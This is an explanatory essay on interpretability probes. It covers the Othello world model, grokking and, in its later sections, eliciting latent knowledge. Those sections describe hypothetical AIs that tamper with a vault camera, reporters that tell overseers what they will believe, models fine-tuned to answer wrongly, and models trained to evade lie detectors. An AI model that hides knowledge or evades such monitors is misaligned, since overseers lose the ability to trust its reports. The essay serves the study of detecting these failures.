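Here X is the activations, Y is what we want to know and V is the class of readers, such as all linear probes. A reader's surprise is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise any reader in the class can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest any can achieve with X. Without the activations, the best prediction is 50 percent, which gives a surprise of 1 bit. A linear probe still has a surprise of 1 bit when given the activations, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A two-layer probe's surprise falls to 0, so its usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

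Xu and colleagues compare this with intercepting an encrypted message. In standard information theory, the message contains a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader with limited computing power, it contains almost no usable information until it is decrypted. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create information in the standard sense. A network's layers can do this by turning information already in the input into a form that simpler readers can use. This is close to Kirsh's idea that explicitness depends on how hard the information is to access, but makes it measurable.

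### When the probe does the work

The two-layer probe calculated the XOR itself. The network held only the two bits and may never have combined them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, it might find the position on an Othello board by replaying the moves.

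Their remedy is a control task. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, out of 45 labels, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always be labelled a verb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

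| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task but could memorise far more, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe that can identify a word can memorise its usual part of speech.

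A control task can detect memorising but can miss a calculation that the probe does itself. If the activations hold our two bits along with enough other detail to tell thousands of inputs apart, a small two-layer probe could calculate the XOR but not memorise thousands of random labels. It would look selective even though the network had never computed the XOR.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task always comes from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The doubt is reasonable, because activations that clearly identify each word already provide part of what the task requires.

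The control also has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let it recover the right answer. Early states did so more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. The control probes could use position too, because their training labels were shuffled only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better than their controls.

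### Changing the board inside a network

If a network only has to report the first of our two bits, a probe may read the second bit perfectly, but flipping that bit in the activations won't change the network's answer. Researchers therefore test whether a network uses information by erasing or altering it and checking whether the output changes. Erasing can mislead, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction from the activations doesn't test whether the network needs the information.

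The best-known test of this kind used Othello, a game in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs and then flips them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on the moves of 20 million random games and never showed it a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. They trained a second network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It made illegal predictions 0.02 percent of the time, so it could not simply have memorised the games.

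Li and colleagues then used probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20.4 percent of squares wrong in the trained network, compared with 26.7 percent in a network with random weights. Two-layer probes got only 1.7 percent wrong in the trained network but about 25 percent in the random one. The random network's activations also carry information about the moves, so a probe that computed the board state itself should have done better there.

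To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They had to repeat the edit at several layers, because later layers also drew on earlier, unedited activations and partly undid the change. They then counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal moves it predicted, judging legality by the edited board.

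| Edited board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The network could not have seen the second kind of board in training, but it predicted the legal moves there almost exactly. This is strong evidence that it was using the board to choose moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can read the network's representation of the board if discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent when the labels were black, white or empty. Li and colleagues had used the black, white and empty labels, and concluded that the representation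 was nonlinear because linear probes couldn't read it.

The difference arises because a disc's colour is an XOR of two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is Black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is White's turn. A linear probe can't combine the two facts in this way. The network didn't need to compute colour, because the legal moves depend on whose discs they are, not on their colour.

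Knowing what to look for also made editing simpler. Adding one vector to the activations at each layer could flip a disc, leaving 0.10 errors on average. The same method could remove a disc, leaving 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

However, the network seems to rely on more than the board. From about the middle of a game, it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use simpler rules that don't need the whole board. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves.

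Later work examined how the network keeps track of the board. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 analysis on the AI Alignment Forum, which found that the network uses a large collection of narrow rules. One rule is that if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The real rule depends on the colours of the discs and is the same for every line on the board.

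If a world model must include a domain's laws as well as its states, this network has only part of one. It represents the board accurately, and changing one square in that representation changes the moves that depend on it, so the representation is the kind of common cause that Davies required. But the network seems to update the board using something more like a collection of heuristics than the rules of Othello.

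### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues suspect that knowledge is often piecemeal in this way, even in networks that perform perfectly. They studied very small networks, each of which draws a single picture. The network receives the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every possible input. The researchers can also display each unit's activations as a picture to see how the network builds up the result.

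One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents for the next generation from a set of 15. After many generations, one lineage produced a picture of a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

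The networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through later ones, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call its organisation fractured, because information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another.

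They also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. This is similar to Davies's test of revision. One change can alter both sides of the bred skull, just as Carol can correct ten sentences at once. The trained network is more like Lena's list, but messier, because she can change one entry without damaging the others.

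The trained network might have an orderly structure that its individual units don't reveal, just as the Othello network had a structure that researchers missed when they looked for black and white pieces. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by examining combinations of units and by changing many weights together in random directions. The skull image from the bred network still varied in meaningful ways, but the one from the trained network did not.

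It is risky to generalise from these networks to large ones, for several reasons:

- The trained network saw every point of its only picture, so it never had to fill in anything missing. It had little to gain from learning that skulls are symmetrical. A network that has to complete thousands of unfamiliar faces would have more to gain. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls, but they had not tried it.
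- The bred skull had symmetrical ancestors. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of its history, before the picture looked like a skull, and people had chosen which pictures to keep. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same breeding method produced more bloated networks when it aimed directly at a finished picture without people choosing. So the direct pursuit of a goal may be more to blame than the usual training method.
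- The evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. It may have acquired a single procedure for adding, or it may have enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

Kumar and colleagues present their paper as an argument for investigating the problem, not as proof that large models have it. The skulls show that networks can behave perfectly on every possible input and still be organised very differently inside. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in networks that learn from varied data.

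### From memorised sums to a general rule

Longer training can reorganise a network that starts by storing each answer separately. In grokking, a network learns its training examples but fails on new ones, then starts getting new ones right much later in training. Researchers often study this with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, 100 + 50 is 37. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses a typical set-up, training the network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and testing it on the rest.

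Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers solve this problem. The network represents each number as a turn around a circle. The number 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113, so together they make 150/113, which is one full turn and another 37/113. The network combines the two turns with a standard formula from trigonometry:

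cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Here α and β are the angles for the two numbers. The network then compares α + β with the angle γ for each possible answer. On this one circle, cos(α + β − γ) is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for the answers on either side. The network therefore uses several circles, and the numbers advance around each at a different speed. The right answer fits every circle, while a wrong answer that fits one well usually fits another badly. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the computation and seeing how the network's performance changed.

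They divided the training into three phases. The network first memorises the training sums. It then gradually builds the rotation method, while the memorised answers still interfere with its performance on new sums. Finally, it removes the memorised answers. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the sudden improvement on new sums comes during this last phase, after the parts of the general method have formed. For a while, the network therefore contains much of a general method that does not yet show in its answers to new sums.

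Training doesn't always lead to this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work that found that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same task.

Researchers may also miss a simple method because they analyse it in the wrong terms. Networks can learn modular multiplication too, but earlier studies suggested that they did so in a less orderly way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent disorder came from a form of analysis suited to addition. The network had turned multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of a fixed number. If we count up to 6 and then start again at 0, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the researcher described the numbers by their exponents, the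 network's activations had a simple pattern, as the Othello board did when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg described the discs by whose they were.

Grokking resembles redescription in that the network keeps changing after it answers every training example correctly. It also moves from something like Lena's list to something like Carol's shared parts. But the network has not mastered addition when these changes begin. It still fails on most sums it hasn't seen, whereas Karmiloff-Smith's children could already handle new cases.

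The cause is probably different too. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking depends on the amount of training data and on weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. Weight decay continues to favour a more economical solution after the network has learned the training sums. In redescription, a stable procedure is supposed to trigger the change, and the child keeps that procedure, whereas the network loses its memorised answers.

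The new method also remains in the weights, where other processes can't use it. It would be better evidence of redescription if the network could use the method to subtract without learning subtraction separately. Grokking shows only that a network can replace many separate answers with one general procedure.

### Readable without being effective

Studies of grokking examine when a method forms. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (September 2026) examined when information that a probe can read begins to affect a language model's behaviour. Xun used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at different points in training, and tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. Each model did four kinds of task, such as answering in a certain format or resisting a distraction.

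| Measure | How Xun obtained it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal readability | A linear probe predicts the correct label from the activations | At least 0.990 for every size from step 1,000 |
| Behavioural readability | The model's own scores for its answers predict the correct label | For the largest model, from 0.524 to 0.909 during training |
| Causal effect | An edit pushes the activations in the direction that the probe reads | No clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of size and training step |

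The first two measures give the chance that a case with one label scores higher than a case with the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For the causal effect, Xun compared each push with pushes of the same length in random directions.

Four of the five exceptions were in the first 2,000 steps, and in those four the push made the right answer less likely. The push helped only in the fifth, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect had disappeared by step 16,000. We would expect about two exceptions among 48 by chance, so this single helpful case is weak evidence. Xun also treats it as possible noise.

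According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but Xun did not observe them becoming causal. No model showed a clear effect at the last training step, so the length of the lag is unknown. If these directions ever become effective, they do so at least 142,000 steps after a probe can read them, which is nearly all of training.

Xun's explanation is that the models represent the information more and more strongly, while later computation hardly uses it. In the largest model, activations along the probe's direction grew 57 times larger during training. But in the three largest models at the last training step, the effect of a push was at most about 0.11 percent of the activations' size along that direction.

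The edit may also have been too limited, since Xun changed the activations at only one place in the network. In the Othello experiments, later layers partly undid such edits, and both teams had to change several layers to get reliable results. Xun argues that the simplest edit is the fairest test of whether a direction that works well for reading information also works well for control, and reports that stronger pushes didn't help. But later layers could still be using other copies of the information, which a stronger push at one place wouldn't rule out. The null results are therefore good evidence against this way of controlling a model, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information at all.

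It is also unclear what the probes were detecting. A model trained for only 1,000 steps can do very little, so a nearly perfect probe may be detecting something simple about the prompts' wording. Running the same probe on a model with random weights, as Li and colleagues did, would help to distinguish this from anything the model has learned. A smaller test on two models from another family, OLMo-2, found results in the same direction, but they counted only as weak support under the rules Xun had set in advance.

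A probe may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. The same applies to probes meant to detect whether a statement is true.

Even if Xun's interpretation is right, the order in the Pythia models is the opposite of that in redescription, where the procedure works first. An outside probe could read the information before the models could answer well. Their answers then improved without any sign that the models relied on the direction the probe had found.

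## Experiments on eliciting what a model knows but does not say

Researchers usually train probes on cases where they already know the right answer, but they most want to use probes where a network knows something that people can't check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given its pictures so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. The system then searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted picture still looks fine.

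Christiano and colleagues think the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond. This is plausible but not certain, because a predictor could learn that certain actions lead to a still picture of a diamond without representing a theft. The orbit network similarly predicted positions almost perfectly with little sign of representing forces.

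If the predictor has this knowledge, the obvious way to extract it is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People have to supply the training answers, so they use simple scenes in which they are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly on these scenes: the direct translator, which answers from the predictor's knowledge, and the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions.

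The translator and the simulator give the same answers on every training scene, so they have the same loss and training does not favour the translator. They disagree only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. But if people misjudge 10 of 10,000 training scenes, the translator's answers differ from theirs 10 times and the simulator's never do, so training favours the simulator.

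ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, but the predictor might represent what is at each point in space. The reporter then has to search all the points for the diamond and choose the matching description. This is a kind of re-encoding, but it differs from Karmiloff-Smith's because the new format has to suit people outside the system. They also can't check the reporter's answer in the cases that matter most, whereas a child who redescribes her knowledge can check whether the new version works for her.

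### Searching for answers that are consistent

One way to avoid relying on human answers is to search a model's activations for a feature that is logically consistent, as truth is. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded a language model's activations for both. They then trained a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, without labels showing which one was true.

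If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "no" statement, the loss for one question is:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises it for being undecided, since one of the two probabilities should be close to 0. For the question about cats, four probes might do as follows:

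| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Favours "no" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss rules out the last two probes but does not distinguish between the first two. The method therefore separates statements into two opposite groups without showing which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues labeled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so the method still needed a little information about the right answers.

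A probe could also get a loss of zero by giving 1 to every statement that ends in "yes" and 0 to every one that ends in "no". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation for each kind of statement before training the probe.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 percent. In another test, they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to give more wrong answers. Most models were not misled, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

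The second result is more interesting because it suggests that the right answers were still readable when the model's output got worse. However, it comes from only one model, and putting wrong answers in a prompt is a mild way to make a model say something false.

### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss is not specific to truth. If h is 1 for questions with any given yes-or-no property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 for the rest, a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A loss of zero therefore doesn't show that a probe has found knowledge.

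Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS finds in practice, because this proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute every such property. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the language model Chinchilla, accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50 percent. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly, as did two simpler methods that look for the main groups in the activations.

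Nobody would add such words to a real set of questions, but opinions are common in ordinary text. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt gave Alice's opinion as "positive" or "negative" and then the answer under test, so the probes may have detected only whether the two words matched. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

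In a less obvious version, the prompt included Alice's answers to example questions about the topic of a text, but not her answer to the final question. She was always wrong about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes still gave the answer she would have given about companies, but answered correctly on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers. The CCS result is close to ARC's problem, because a representation of what someone believes is as consistent as a representation of what is true.

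Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and one of the simpler methods agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, although the simpler method ignores consistency. CCS may therefore mostly find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

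Probes trained on right answers have a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both CCS and a probe that another team had trained on labelled statements, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Truth is universal* explains one of these failures. Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", did not work on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany".

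A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones because it may have learned whether a statement links the right things, instead of whether it is true. These properties match for affirmative statements, but truth in general is an exclusive-or. A simple statement is true if it links the right things and has no "not", or if it links the wrong things and has one. Training on both kinds of statement removes this ambiguity but leaves others. For example, the probe might still learn whether most people accept a statement instead of whether it is true.

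### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can make progress on the diamond problem by using questions whose answers they know and training the model to get them wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob's mistake was to raise the first digit of the answer by one. Given 34 + 25, a model should accept 59 for Alice and 69 for Bob.

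Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This imitates a situation where people can check only simple cases in which the model behaves well. On Alice's questions, the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. Testing the probe on Bob's questions, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned.

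They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a case whose right label is "true" above one whose right label is "false". A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one that read the right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hardest questions, so it recovered about three quarters of the difference:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

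The unrounded figure is 75 percent, and the best method recovered 89 percent without the added step from easy to hard questions. This is good evidence that the models still represented the right answers when they gave Bob's wrong ones. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers also tended not to follow the model's output when applied to Alice's questions, which suggests a shared representation of the facts.

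Probes in the middle layers usually matched the right answer, but some in later layers matched what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, measured only on the kind of questions it was trained on. An investigator could apply this rule without knowing the right answers to any of Bob's questions.

CCS recovered 54 percent of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions. That is a serious weakness, because the main reason to avoid labels is to learn from questions nobody can answer. However, CCS rarely learned to copy the model's output. When it worked on Alice's questions, it usually worked on Bob's too.

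Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answers were unreliable without determining the correct answers. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged responses that differed from the usual pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. Some of that success may come from detecting Bob's name, because the versions based on supervised probes still scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on questions about who wrote a book, where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

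Knowledge may be easier to elicit from these models than from a model in ARC's problem. Fine-tuning added a mistake to a model that already had the relevant knowledge, and nothing rewarded the model for hiding that knowledge. In the models Mallen and colleagues compared, the best method recovered 76 percent when fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights and 69 percent when it changed all the weights. Eliciting knowledge might be even harder with a model that had learned to give misleading answers throughout its training.

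### Where truth probes stand in 2026

Newer tests use models that lie for more varied reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute reports a study of four lie detectors on 31 open models, the largest with a trillion weights. Two of the detectors were probes, one used the probabilities of the model's answers, and one read the model's written reasoning. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the study also included 13 models that had learned hidden beliefs in training, and the researchers verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these 13 models.

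Judging a detector by lies that a prompt produces is risky because the prompt contains the instruction to lie, so a probe may respond to the instruction rather than to a conflict between the model's answer and its knowledge. A hidden belief that comes from training gives the probe no such clue. Reading such a model's written reasoning helps verify what it believes, but these models may be unusual, since a model could hide something without writing about it.

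*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents another way to read knowledge that a model withholds, and reports that training can produce a model that evades it. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks in an audit. The AI company Anthropic points out the more basic limit that a lie detector judges only what a model asserts. A model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. In the vault, a reporter that described the picture accurately and never mentioned the camera would pass the test.

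As of 2026, probes can often distinguish true statements from false ones in tests that resemble their training. They can provide evidence in an investigation, but researchers can't yet rely on them to show that a model is honest.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model's internal states can contain more than its answers even when it isn't lying. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) investigated facts that a model can recognise internally but doesn't express. They scored knowledge of a fact by how often a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Suppose a question has two correct answers, differing only in wording, and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If the model gives the correct answer a higher probability in three pairs, its expressed knowledge is 0.5. If a probe of its internal states ranks the correct answer higher in all six,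 its internal knowledge is 1, and the difference is hidden knowledge.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that facts in a model's intermediate states often do not appear in the text it generates. The ranking method is fairer than comparing a probe's score with the share of questions a model gets right, because the probe and the model rank the same answers. But a model that writes freely has to find an answer, not just judge one it is given, as the probe does.

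*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the gap between what a model knows and what it says in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training text. The researchers could therefore check how often a model had seen a fact. They wrote multiple-choice questions about common names and concepts, and about others that occurred exactly once in the training text. For the rare ones, they report that a probe could separate the cases 84 percent of the time, while the models expressed the fact only 54 percent of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models.

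Part of this gap probably comes from comparing two different kinds of score. In the results for common and rare facts together, the largest model answered 83.0 percent of questions on academic subjects correctly, while the linear probe scored 71.3 percent. A model can't answer from information that its activations lack, so the probe's score must measure something else or miss some of the information the model uses. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't directly measure hidden knowledge, even when the probe scores higher.

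Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were right. They conclude that models judge themselves reliably on facts from their training (83 percent) but no better than chance on events after it (49 percent). The first figure is less impressive than it looks when compared with two fixed strategies. A model that always called its answers right would score the same as its accuracy, and one that always called them wrong would score the same as its error rate.

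| Model size and questions | Answers that were right | Correct self-judgements | Score for always saying "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, academic facts from training | 75.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% |
| 7 billion weights, later news | 33.9% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| 32 billion weights, academic facts from training | 83.0% | 83.8% | 17.0% |
| 32 billion weights, later news | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |

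On facts from training, the largest model did hardly better than if it had labeled every answer correct. The smallest model labeled almost every answer wrong, which made it look better on the news it had never seen. As with the networks that bet on their own answers, a change in overall confidence can look like self-knowledge.

The gap between what a model knows and what it says can involve skills as well as facts. Choo and colleagues tested whether a model's activations show what a request requires before the model writes anything. They sorted requests into eight classes by whether they need outside information, whether they need further processing and whether they change something in the world. Linear probes identified the exact class 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time. The same models did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words.

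The probes had an advantage, though, because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests while each model saw only four examples. The classes also follow some unusual rules: "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user may intend to book one, because the researchers went by the verb. A probe can pick up such rules from many examples, while a model that fails to follow them may just have misunderstood the task. A stronger result is that the probes beat text-only classifiers by about 20 to 24 points on 220 misleadingly worded requests, so the activations did make information about the requests easier to read. To show that the models failed to express something they knew, the researchers would have to give the models and the probes equally good information about the classes.

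Some of a model's internal signals indicate whether it is likely to answer correctly but don't contain the answer. In a small study, *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. For one model, Qwen, the probes could predict this well even where step-by-step reasoning had made the answers worse. To do this, a probe would need only a signal that the question is hard, not the answer.

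### Whether training reveals knowledge or adds it

A probe might learn a task from its labels, and fine-tuning the whole model raises the same worry on a larger scale. A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning may have already known the answer or may have just learned it. When the facts are independent of one another, researchers can tell which by testing the model on facts left out of the fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with their invented biographies, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the models where the people in the test were born.

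Eliciting a skill is harder to separate from teaching it, because practice on some sums can teach a method that works for others. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed this using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They gave out the rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. Any improvement must then depend on something other than the rewards, such as what the model could already do and the wording of the prompt.

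The experiment compared two saved versions of the same OLMo 2 model. One was saved at the end of its main training on web text, and the other slightly later, after some training on selected material that included more task-focused text. Both versions were trained on the same written answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best accuracy after |
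|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The average gains are modest, and the researchers could identify the best runs only by checking them against the right answers. Choosing the best of 16 runs supplies only 4 bits of information about correctness. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the later version must already have contained most of what it needed to reach 80 percent.

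The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text but kept an instruction to solve a mathematical problem and show the reasoning. This training raised one model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent. Training seems to have made the model more likely to use an approach that the instruction brought out.

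Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the highest expected performance that an allowed kind of training can produce from its current state within a given budget. Two versions of a model can start with the same performance and still differ greatly in reachability. In one experiment, two versions both solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent.

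Those two figures alone can't show how much the second version already knew, because correct rewards may have taught it something. The second version might also have known no more arithmetic than the first but been better prepared to learn it. The random rewards are better evidence that training can reveal an ability, though they work only for tasks where the answer can be worked out from the question, which excludes facts such as the name of a stranger's mother.

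Whether training teaches a model something new or brings out what it already knows also seems to depend partly on the model's size. Ye and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning and concluded that reinforcement learning built new reasoning ability in smaller models but mainly helped larger ones find correct answers in fewer attempts. The difference between teaching and bringing out knowledge is therefore probably one of degree. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, training that makes it succeed every time reveals knowledge it already had, but also makes that knowledge much easier to use.

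Even examples in the prompt, which don't change the weights, can help in more than one way. In the smallest model Ye and colleagues tested, examples raised accuracy by 3.5 points on academic facts from training and by 3.7 points on current events from after training. Ye and colleagues say such examples help only with knowledge a model has already encoded, but here the examples may simply have shown the model how to handle multiple-choice questions.

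### When an internal signal counts as a belief

A probe that predicts the truth of statements very well might be detecting what the model believes, or only something that usually goes with truth, such as whether most people would agree with the statement.

Burns and colleagues have reason to expect a real representation of truth, because knowing what is true helps with many prediction tasks. They also found that CCS often transferred between unrelated tasks. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post that accompanies Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, likewise rejects recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs as resting on a philosophical mistake. It objects to the methods for measuring beliefs, which it predicts will fail even if models have beliefs.

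The main reason for doubt, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. Collin Burns had suggested that there might be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues think there could be very many. Mallen and colleagues' results make the search look more manageable, since their probes kept finding the right answer when the prompt changed from Alice to Bob. But they knew the right answers and had only one set of mistakes to rule out.

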